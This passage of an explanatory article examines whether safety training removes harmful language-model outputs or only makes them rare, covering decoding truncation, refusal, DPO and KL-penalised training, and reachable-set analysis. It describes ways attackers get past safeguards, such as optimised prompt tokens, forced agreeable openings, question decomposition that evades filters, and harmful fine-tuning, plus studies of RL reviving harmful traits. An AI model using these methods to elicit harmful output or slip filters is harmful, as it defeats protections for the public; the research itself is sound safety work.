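# Can safety training make outputs unreachable or only improbable?

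## What it means for an output to be unreachable

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of writing, after which it will continue almost anything, including a request for help with a crime. Safety training is any later training meant to stop the model from producing harmful outputs, and refusal training is the part that teaches it to decline requests. A safety-trained chatbot normally refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the refusal doesn't show whether training has removed the dangerous answer from the model or only made it unlikely. People also mean different things when they say that a model "can't" produce something.

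Developers mostly use three methods of safety training. In supervised refusal training, they pair harmful requests with written refusals and raise the probability of those refusals. In preference training, they take two responses to the same request and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, they score responses the model writes and make the high-scoring ones more likely. All three methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but don't change the arithmetic that uses those weights to produce text. That arithmetic already settles part of the question of whether safety training can make an output unreachable.

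### From tokens to strings

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole string is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, which Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, take as the definition of a language model. For a prompt x and an output y of n tokens:

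P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so finite logits give every token a probability above zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is above zero too. The support of a model, for a given prompt, is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, which draws each token at random according to its softmax probability, the support is every string that fits within the length limit. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) treats this as a nuisance because the softmax necessarily gives some probability to continuations that no sensible writer would produce.

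"Above zero" can be very small. A token whose logit lies 20 below the top one has a probability of at most about two in a billion, and ten such tokens in a row have a joint probability of roughly 10⁻⁸⁷. (Computers do round. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of more than about 104 between a logit and the top one comes out as exactly zero, but that is an accident of the number format and not something the model learned.)

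Pretraining discourages a model from giving any token zero probability. The penalty for each token of the training text is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the loss would be infinite if a token with zero probability appeared in the text. Hewitt and colleagues accordingly describe a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a small, nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. They call this picture idealised, but the loss explains why a model would keep some probability on every token. Safety training starts from such a model and can lower a logit by any finite amount, but this cannot reduce a softmax probability to exactly zero.

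### Decoding rules put the zeros in

Few deployed systems use plain sampling. A decoding rule chooses each next token using the softmax probabilities, and some decoding rules give certain tokens a probability of exactly zero.

Sampling at any temperature T above zero leaves every token with a nonzero probability. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gives a sampling formula that divides every logit by T before the softmax. The ratio between the probabilities of tokens i and j is then exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), where zᵢ and zⱼ are their logits. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and a temperature above 1 shifts it toward the less likely ones.

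Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, describe it as the limit of temperature sampling as T goes to zero. Ties aside, each prompt has a single output, and every other string has probability zero for that prompt. We therefore can't infer what greedy decoding can produce from full support under sampling, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) point out in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*.

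Some tokens have a positive probability under every prompt but are never the greedy choice. In the simplest case, a token's logit is the dot product of the network's final internal vector and the token's output vector. If that output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, the token's logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) reports a search for such tokens in translation and language models, which found them in limited cases where they did not matter much.

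Zero probabilities usually come from truncation, which keeps an allowed set of tokens at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and sets all the others to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. That set may hold one token or a thousand, depending on the text so far.

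Discarding low-probability tokens was meant to improve prose, because plain sampling eventually draws a very unlikely token and the text becomes incoherent. Finlayson and Koller (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token is one that real language could contain. These cutoffs take no account of harm, and they can be crude. Hewitt and colleagues point out that GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, gives the word "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 removes every other continuation.

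Exact zeros are therefore common. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists the default settings of eight open models, and all eight truncate. For example, Llama 3.1 uses top-p at 0.9 with a temperature of 0.6, and Gemma 3 uses top-p at 0.95 with top-k at 64. But the zeros come from these settings, which anyone who runs the model can change. Lin and colleagues measured how much the settings matter with a program that searches the token sequences a decoding rule permits. It spends up to ten minutes per prompt looking for a harmful response at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical response of the same length. On 128 harmful prompts put to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it found one for 24 percent of prompts under the default settings and for more than 90 percent under top-k sampling with k at 5, 10 or 20.

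The proposed explanation is that when a safety-trained model puts nearly all its probability on the opening words of a refusal, top-p removes everything else, whereas top-k must keep k tokens however improbable they are. The 24 percent is a lower bound because the search ran out of time on about 70 percent of the prompts. It established that no such response existed for only about 6 percent.

### A model with four outputs

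A toy model shows how an output's reachability depends on the prompt. The model has four possible outputs, each a single token, and accepts two prompts. Prompt 1 is a plain harmful request, and prompt 2 is the same request in an unusual wording.

| Output | Logit, prompt 1 | Probability, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Probability, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 6 | 87.9% | 1 | 4.1% |
| Harmless general answer | 4 | 11.9% | 2 | 11.2% |
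| Gibberish | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 1.5% |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 0.03% | 4 | 83.1% |

Greedy decoding produces the refusal for prompt 1. Plain sampling gives the harmful answer about once in 3,400 tries, so a tester who draws ten samples will almost certainly miss it, while a user who draws 10,000 has a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The rate falls to about one in nine million at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 1.3 percent at a temperature of 2. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the refusal and the harmless answer, so the harmful answer has a probability of exactly zero.

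Under prompt 2, greedy decoding produces the harmful answer. The same top-p setting that made this answer impossible under prompt 1 now raises its probability to 88 percent, because truncation removes the refusal along with the gibberish. The model therefore cannot refuse under this setting.

If the developers train further on prompt 1 until the harmful logit there drops from −2 to −20, the harmful answer becomes a one-in-200-billion event under prompt 1, but the right half of the table need not change at all. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one does affect the others, and people have to measure by how much. The reversal also happens in real models. Bhargava and colleagues found that at most four well-chosen prompt tokens could turn some of a model's least likely next tokens into its most likely one.

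### Four claims behind one word

"The model cannot produce this" may mean any of four things, depending on the assumed access, meaning what the person trying to get the output controls.

| Claim | What has to be true | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero probability | For this prompt and decoding rule, the output's probability is exactly zero | One fixed prompt, any number of samples |
| No effective prompt | No allowed prompt raises the output's probability to a stated threshold | Any allowed prompt, with unlimited time to look for it |
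| No findable prompt | No search within a stated budget discovers a prompt that does so | The prompt, plus a limited amount of money, time or queries |
| No cheap restoration | No change to the weights below a stated size brings the output back | The weights |

These senses of "unreachable" cannot be ranked from weak to strong. In the toy model with top-p sampling, the harmful answer has zero probability under prompt 1, even though the prompt in the next column is effective. Conversely, under plain sampling a string may have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁷ for every prompt, so that no prompt is effective although the probability is never zero. The probability of any particular string also shrinks exponentially with its length, so Lin and colleagues compare a harmful response with typical responses of equal length instead of using one fixed threshold.

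If no effective prompt exists, nobody can find one, but a prompt that nobody can find may still exist. Most of the practical argument about safeguards concerns prompts that exist but are hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports finding universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. But according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times more expert time for one model than for another released six months earlier.

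*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of jailbreaking in dollars. Its testers ran the same automated attacks against four leading systems and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker with their tools would have needed about $58 to find one that worked across every domain for Grok 4.5. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI cautions that this figure doesn't certify safety, because it holds for one toolkit and a low-effort attacker. The figure also applies to whole products, including the filters around the model, so it is weak evidence of what training alone achieved.

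Evidence about what prompts can make a model output does not carry over to someone who can change its weights. In the toy model, anyone who can edit the table can make the harmful answer the greedy choice under prompt 1 by adding a little over 8 to one logit, whether or not prompt 2 exists. People do the equivalent to real models by fine-tuning, a short further round of training, and Jiang and Haghtalab cite several works in which fine-tuning made safe models unsafe. Control of the input vectors is a level of access between prompts and weights. A network receives each token as a list of numbers, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can feed it lists that correspond to no token. Results that assume this access may not hold for a person typing into a chat window.

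### String, behaviour and information

The claims above do not define "the output". It could mean an exact string, a behaviour (any text of a harmful kind), or information that the user does not already have.

The probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that are instances of it. If ten billion different texts would each serve as a working set of instructions, and each has a probability of one in a trillion, the behaviour turns up in one sample out of a hundred. Showing that one such text is very improbable therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences and note that two members of a class need not share any tokens. Someone still has to decide which texts belong to the class. Lin and colleagues use another language model as a judge to label each response harmful or not, and any claim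 that a behaviour is unreachable is only as reliable as those labels.

Exact strings are too easy to reach. If a user pastes a page of dangerous instructions into a chat and asks the model to repeat it, a model that copies well will do so. That puts the string in the reachable set (the outputs that some allowed input can make the greedy choice, or raise to a stated probability), but the user has learned nothing because they supplied every word. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* when deciding whether a model has memorised a text. If a text counts as memorised whenever some prompt produces it, then every text is memorised, since the prompt may contain it.

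Their remedy is to compare lengths. They divide the number of tokens in the text by the number in the shortest prompt that produces it under greedy decoding, and count the text as memorised when the ratio exceeds 1. A prompt that contains the text and asks the model to copy it fails this test, because it is longer than the text. A famous quotation passed on the chat version of Llama 2, and still passed when the model was instructed to abstain from quotations. The model then refused a plain request for the quotation, but a few optimised tokens still produced it, so most of it must have come from the weights. As they acknowledge, the test can wrongly count a text as memorised, since a short request to count to 1,000 also yields a long text.

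Copying can cause harm even when the attacker already knows the output. Jiang and Haghtalab discuss repeat-after-me attacks as a moderate risk for language models, but point out that robots are different, because an attacker may know exactly which flight path would crash a drone into something, and the harm comes from making the drone fly it. Known text can also help an attacker get new information. If an attacker can force a response to begin with a few words of agreement, those words contain no information themselves, but they make the model much more likely to go on to supply something the attacker did not know.

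Information can also leak without any forbidden output. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, distinguish an adversary who wants to force a prohibited text out of a model from one who wants to end up knowing a prohibited thing. The second can ask a series of innocuous questions and put the answers together. To measure success they compare the adversary's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, p₀, with its confidence afterwards, p₁:

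leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

The formula includes the factor p₁ because the ratio alone is misleading. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold gains, but with natural logarithms the first scores about 2 and the second about 0.02. The lower score makes sense because the second adversary still gives the answer less than a 1% chance.

In the experiments, small language models acted as adversaries, questioning a larger model behind input and output filters. They used multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, and an attack typically took six exchanges. On the biology questions, splitting the question into parts leaked 0.95 on average with one adversary model and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.43 and 0.28 for a standard jailbreaking method, and it triggered the filters less often. On chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear for only one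 of the two adversaries. Answering multiple-choice questions is a weak proxy for being able to do anything dangerous, but the result shows that a model can avoid producing any prohibited sentence and still reveal much of the information the prohibition was meant to protect.

Any measure of information needs a baseline, and that baseline changes over time. Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks in July 2026, and one part of the score is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when by assumption no other tool could, would rate as serious, but the same jailbreak with the same output rates zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

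## How safety training lowers the probability of an output

Softmax probabilities never reach zero, so in practice it matters how strongly a training method keeps lowering the probability of a harmful output that is already rare. Supervised refusal training, preference training and reinforcement learning differ in this, and in which other outputs become more likely as a result.

### Supervised refusal training

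Supervised refusal training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the written refusal. Suppose a request has only two possible outcomes, a refusal with logit zᵣ and a harmful answer with logit zₕ, and let p be the probability of the harmful answer. The refusal then has probability 1 − p, and the loss is

L = −log(1 − p) = log(exp(zₕ) + exp(zᵣ)) − zᵣ

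Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂zₕ = p  and  ∂L/∂zᵣ = −p

Gradient descent moves each logit a small step against its gradient. With learning rate η, one step lowers the harmful logit by ηp and raises the refusal logit by ηp, so the difference zₕ − zᵣ falls by 2ηp. A small change in that difference changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Writing t for the learning rate times the number of steps, we get

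dp/dt = −2p²(1 − p)

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the solution is roughly p = 1/(2t). A model that starts at p = 0.2 reaches one in 100 at t ≈ 49, one in 1,000 at t ≈ 500 and one in 10,000 at t ≈ 5,000. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as much training, because the harmful logit falls at a rate proportional to p, and p never reaches zero. The same holds for a full vocabulary, where the loss lowers the logit of each token other than the one in the training text at a rate equal to its own current probability.

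Real networks differ from this model because all prompts share the same weights. Training on refusals of other requests can keep lowering p after its own gradient has become small, and unrelated training can raise p again.

Most developers also use an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the refusal examples were the only source of gradient, this division would roughly cancel the gradient's fading, so the logits would move apart at a steady rate and p would fall exponentially. The 1/t law therefore describes plain gradient descent, not refusal training in general. An exponential fall doesn't reach zero in a finite number of steps either.

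The derivation's largest omission is prompts outside the training data. As in the four-output model, training on one wording of a prompt does not necessarily lower the probability of the harmful answer under another. The derivation also covers only the text of the refusal. The training data contain no examples of how a response should continue once it has begun to comply, so the loss does not directly affect the probabilities of those later tokens.

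### Objectives that push a response down

Developers can also penalise the unwanted text itself. Welleck and colleagues introduced one such method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), and an early use was to stop models from repeating themselves. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) gives the loss added for each unwanted token c as −log(1 − p(c)).

With two outcomes, the unlikelihood loss is the same as the previous loss, since 1 − p is the refusal's probability. With more outcomes, the gradient on the unwanted token's logit is still p(c), but the loss doesn't specify what should replace that token. Training raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain most. In the four-output model, unlikelihood training against the harmful answer under prompt 2 would at first raise the logit of the harmless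 general answer almost three times as fast as the refusal's.

Gradient ascent on the harmful text minimises log p directly, where p is the output's probability. The gradient on the output's logit has size 1 − p, which approaches its maximum of 1 as the output gets rarer, so the probability falls exponentially even under plain gradient descent on log p. But this loss has no minimum, so training never stops pushing the probability down. The method is used mostly in unlearning.

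### Preference training can lower both responses

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a widely used form of preference training. It takes a prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a dispreferred response y⁻, and minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model (a frozen copy from before this stage), β is a positive constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

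In the two-outcome model, DPO's updates also shrink as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, but the harmful probability eventually falls roughly as t to the power −1/β. With β at 0.1 and the same starting probability of 0.2, DPO brings the harmful probability below one in a billion with the same amount of training that supervised refusal needed to reach one in 1,000. This apparent advantage depends on the refusal receiving all the probability that the harmful answer loses.

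With more than two possible outputs, the loss doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. If the preferred response drops from 0.5 to 0.05 and the dispreferred one drops from 0.1 to 0.0001, the ratio improves from 5 to 500, but about 0.55 of the total probability moves to outputs outside the training pair.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this likelihood displacement and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small open model, to give a preferred answer, then used DPO to train it to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

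One proposed explanation is that DPO favours tokens whose output vectors point along the difference between the preferred and dispreferred tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other can cancel the negation and leave a vector that may point towards "Yes".

Training a model only to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse them less often. Razin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. They had each model write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferable, and used DPO to train each model on its own pairs. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs compared one refusal with another. The training reduced the refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for the Gemma model and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for the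 Llama model.

The theory yields a score for how similar a model's internal vectors are for the two responses in a pair. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response also raised them, but by less. Displacement is therefore avoidable, but it shows that training can make harmful behaviour more likely even when it makes one harmful text less likely.

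*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives another account of where the probability goes, attributing the joint fall of both responses to a "squeezing effect". As *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises it, DPO moves probability from nearly every response to the one that was already most likely. This helps safety if that response is a refusal, but could hurt it if the response is harmful and differs from the harmful one in the training pair.

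### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let r(y) be the score, or reward, that reinforcement learning gives to a response y. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that the trained model writes. For one prompt, the objective to maximise is

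J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof.

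The factor exp(r(y)/β) is never zero, so π* gives nonzero probability to exactly the same outputs as the reference model. This is because the penalty's slope becomes unbounded as an output's probability approaches zero. If one of these outputs had zero probability, moving a tiny amount of probability back onto it would raise the objective, however low its reward.

Suppose the reference model refuses a request with probability 0.8 and gives a harmful answer with probability 0.2. Let the harmful answer's reward be 5 lower than the refusal's, and let β be 0.5. The ratio of harmful to refusing probability at the optimum is

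(0.2/0.8) × exp(−5/0.5) = 0.25 × 0.0000454 ≈ 0.0000114

The harmful answer's default probability is now about 1 in 88,000. This result is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 1 raises the probability to about 1 in 600, and halving it to 0.25 lowers the probability to about 1 in 2 billion.

Training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by the same factor for all prompts with the same reward gap. If the reference model complied 99 percent of the time under a given prompt, the trained model would still comply 0.45 percent of the time, about 400 times the rate in the example, even if the training covered that prompt perfectly.

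Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. No finite amount of evidence can reduce a nonzero prior to zero, so any output with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability under the posterior.

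They also examined two ways to give an output a probability of exactly zero. The first is to remove the penalty, in which case the optimum puts all probability on the highest-reward text. They consider this a failure and call it distribution collapse, because the model loses its fluency and variety. The second is an all-or-nothing target, which assigns zero to any text with a forbidden feature, such as a curse word, and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. A language model's weights may be unable to represent such a target, and they cannot represent it with finite logits under plain sampling. A program can achieve it exactly by discarding every forbidden sample and drawing again.

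The worked figure is the value at which the objective would settle, not a measurement of any model. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a set distance.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a supervised stage followed by reinforcement learning that penalises unsafe outputs according to their severity. If the reward in the formula above included such a penalty, less harmful outputs would keep more of their probability than more harmful ones. A response with a reward only 2 lower than the refusal's would end with a probability of about 1 in 220.

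### Rare outputs give almost no training signal

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written. In the two-outcome model with a reward gap of 5, ignoring the penalty, the expected push on the harmful logit is 5p(1 − p). This is 0.8 when p is 0.2, and about 14,000 times smaller when p is 1.1 in 100,000.

A real training run estimates this small average from samples, most of which contain nothing to learn from. A popular algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), draws a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response against the others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a prompt supplies no gradient if all its responses earn the same reward. With groups of 16 and a 1.1 in 100,000 chance that a response is harmful, only about one group in 5,500 would contain a harmful response.

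*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a prompt's expected gradient is close to zero whenever the reward varies little across the model's responses to it. Adam does not solve this problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and such a prompt still contributes almost nothing to that gradient compared with the others.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) expressed the same dependence using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s(y) be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω(y) be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency is then the covariance of ω and s over the model's responses. If no response shows the trait, s is constant, so the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency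 cannot change.

The equation also means that training can make a trait more common even if nobody meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. In the same way, later training for another purpose could revive a harmful behaviour that safety training had made rare, if the model still sometimes produces the behaviour during that later training and the behaviour tends to accompany high reward.

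An output that safety training has made rare is harder for later training to bring back. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes safety training as a buffer, because the model seldom samples the harmful behaviour and later training therefore has little chance to reinforce it. In one environment that rewarded harmful exploitation, larger chat models showed little or none of it, while two base models of similar size, without safety training, learned a great deal. Rarity also stops training from removing the output, because training gets only a weak signal from outputs the model seldom samples.

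Training can lower measured risk without bringing it to zero. *The Missing Half* (2026) tracked risky responses over 60 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for working code. The risk dropped quickly, then settled at a low but nonzero level. When the researchers added a reward for following instructions, the risk rose during training. These results are only suggestive because the run was short and the reward did not target safety.

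The training objective also affects how strongly training penalises rare, severely unsafe outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on average reward allows very safe responses to offset rare but severely unsafe ones. The paper builds instead on conditional value at risk, which optimises the average over the worst fraction of outputs. This puts more weight on the tail, but on-policy training can still penalise a rare output only after sampling it.

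Measuring the probability of rare outputs takes special methods, since 500 ordinary samples have only a 5 percent chance of including an output with a probability of one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results to match the original model. With 500 samples, this method could estimate probabilities of harmful outputs of around one in 10,000.

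### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's support

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than change the probabilities of outputs a model already produces. Most of the evidence is about raising the probability of correct solutions in mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check each answer. This evidence is relevant to safety training because the algorithms are the same and because it tests how much we can infer from never seeing a model produce an output.

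Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a sceptical answer to the question in their title, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems before training than after it, with 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25 questions.

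Later work on small models also suggests that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from answers the model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that a model failed under greedy decoding before training and solved afterward. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to 120 competition problems. Wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token instead. This changed about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement from training. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", with no other substitutions, recovered 35 percent.

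Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, separated two meanings of support. Exact support is support in the sense used so far, and it includes every permitted string from the start. Empirical support is the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. Their main test was ProRL, a recipe from Nvidia for unusually long reinforcement learning, whose developers had reported that it expands what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues ran the model before and after this training with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Three of the puzzles show how differently the comparison can turn out:

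| Puzzle | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Before, most attempts | After, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

Across all benchmarks, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original had never solved and failed 175 that the original had solved. Both versions solved 2,388. Every trained model tested lost more questions in total than it gained, but the trained models generally kept more than nine tenths of the original's successes. Those losses were side effects of training, so they are little evidence of how far a penalty aimed at a particular output could suppress it. Some losses may also come from the decoding rule, because Wu and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues,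 sampled with top-p at 0.95, which cuts more tokens when a model's probabilities are more concentrated.

An output can be reachable even if it never appears in a large sample. If n independent samples contain no success, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 8,192 samples, Wu and colleagues calculate this limit as about 3.7 in 10,000. The harmful answer in the worked example has a probability of 1.1 in 100,000, far below that limit, and a test of 8,192 samples would miss it about 91 percent of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly treats pass@k as only a practical proxy for support.

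Results from ProRL support the optimistic view that training can expand what a model can solve in practice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, notes that ProRL kept extending what its model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others. ProRL periodically resets the reference model to the current one. Under the formula for the optimum, a second full round in the worked example would multiply the harmful answer's probability by exp(−10) again, lowering it from 1.1 in 100,000 to about 5 in 10 billion. Resets therefore let probabilities move much further in either direction without changing which outputs have nonzero probability.

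Other successes came from changing what the model trains on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training stalls because a problem the model never solves yields no correct attempt to reinforce. *h1* (2025) trained a model on progressively longer problems, and the trained model beat the original on still longer ones even when both had 128 attempts. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can build a new composite skill if the model already has the component skills.

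Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for a factory puzzle, so that the training data could not have contained solutions in it. Their starting model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and it did not improve when they rewarded only complete solutions. They then gave partial credit for each test case passed. This produced very few complete solutions, but the model no longer failed every attempt. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

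Wu and colleagues' formula implies that 128 failures on one problem are compatible with a success probability of up to 2.3 percent, so a modest number of additional samples might have produced the solutions before the further training. The result still shows that further training can make a behaviour reliable after 128 attempts failed to produce it.

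## Measuring which outputs a prompt can reach

Safety training lowers the probability of a harmful output under the prompts it covers, but an attacker can try others. To describe what those other prompts can do, several research groups have borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a machine. An engineer designing an autopilot, for example, needs to know which positions and speeds the controls can bring the aircraft to from its current state. These form the aircraft's "reachable set". In the case of a language model, the model is the system, the text so far is its state, and the prompt is the control input, so the reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce from that state. If the reachable set contains every possible output from every starting state, the system is controllable.

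To apply these definitions to a language model, researchers have to decide which inputs to allow and how probable an output must become before it counts as reached. The answer depends heavily on these decisions.

### Two definitions of the reachable set

Soatto and colleagues use a probability threshold θ. Their θ-reachable set is

R_θ = { y in R : P(y) ≥ θ }

where R is the set of complete sentences that the model could generate at all. They need the threshold because R, like the support under plain sampling, can include every string. They also restrict attention to "meaningful" sentences, meaning those that someone could assemble from pieces of text found on the internet. In their sense, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes that sentence almost certain within a finite number of steps.

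Soatto and colleagues argue that a well-trained chatbot meets this standard, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaning. Their argument depends on a postulate that every meaningful sentence is the model's response to some input. (Mathematicians call such a function surjective, and later work has examined which network architectures have this property.) They call the postulate the most fragile element of their analysis and say that nobody can yet run experiments large enough to test it. The postulate also already assumes most of the conclusion. One of their theorems gives a demanding sufficient condition for controllability. With the rest of the conversation held fixed, every possible reply must be produced by exactly one version of a single user entry.

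Soatto and colleagues measure how hard a model is to steer by the smallest expected number of turns an adversary needs to get a toxic response. They argue that a model trained on both toxic and harmless text should require at least as many turns as one trained only on harmless text, because it can detect toxic text more reliably. They did not test this prediction.

Bhargava and colleagues objected that restricting the analysis to meaningful sentences makes it hard to apply, because real users can type anything. Soatto and colleagues concede that they cannot predict the reachable set of a model given gibberish. This is a serious gap for safety, since an attacker has no reason to write sensible prompts.

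Bhargava and colleagues start with a fixed piece of text x₀ and place a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. They call an output y reachable if some such prompt makes the model, using greedy decoding, continue x₀ with exactly y. They exclude the trivial case in which the user writes y and leaves the model nothing to generate.

Nobody can check every possible output, so they propose a statistical measure called k-ε controllability. Take a dataset of pairs, each made up of a starting text x₀ and a target output y, and let Rᵏ(x₀) be the set of outputs reachable from x₀ with at most k prompt tokens. The model is k-ε controllable on that dataset if, for a randomly chosen pair,

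Pr[ y is not in Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

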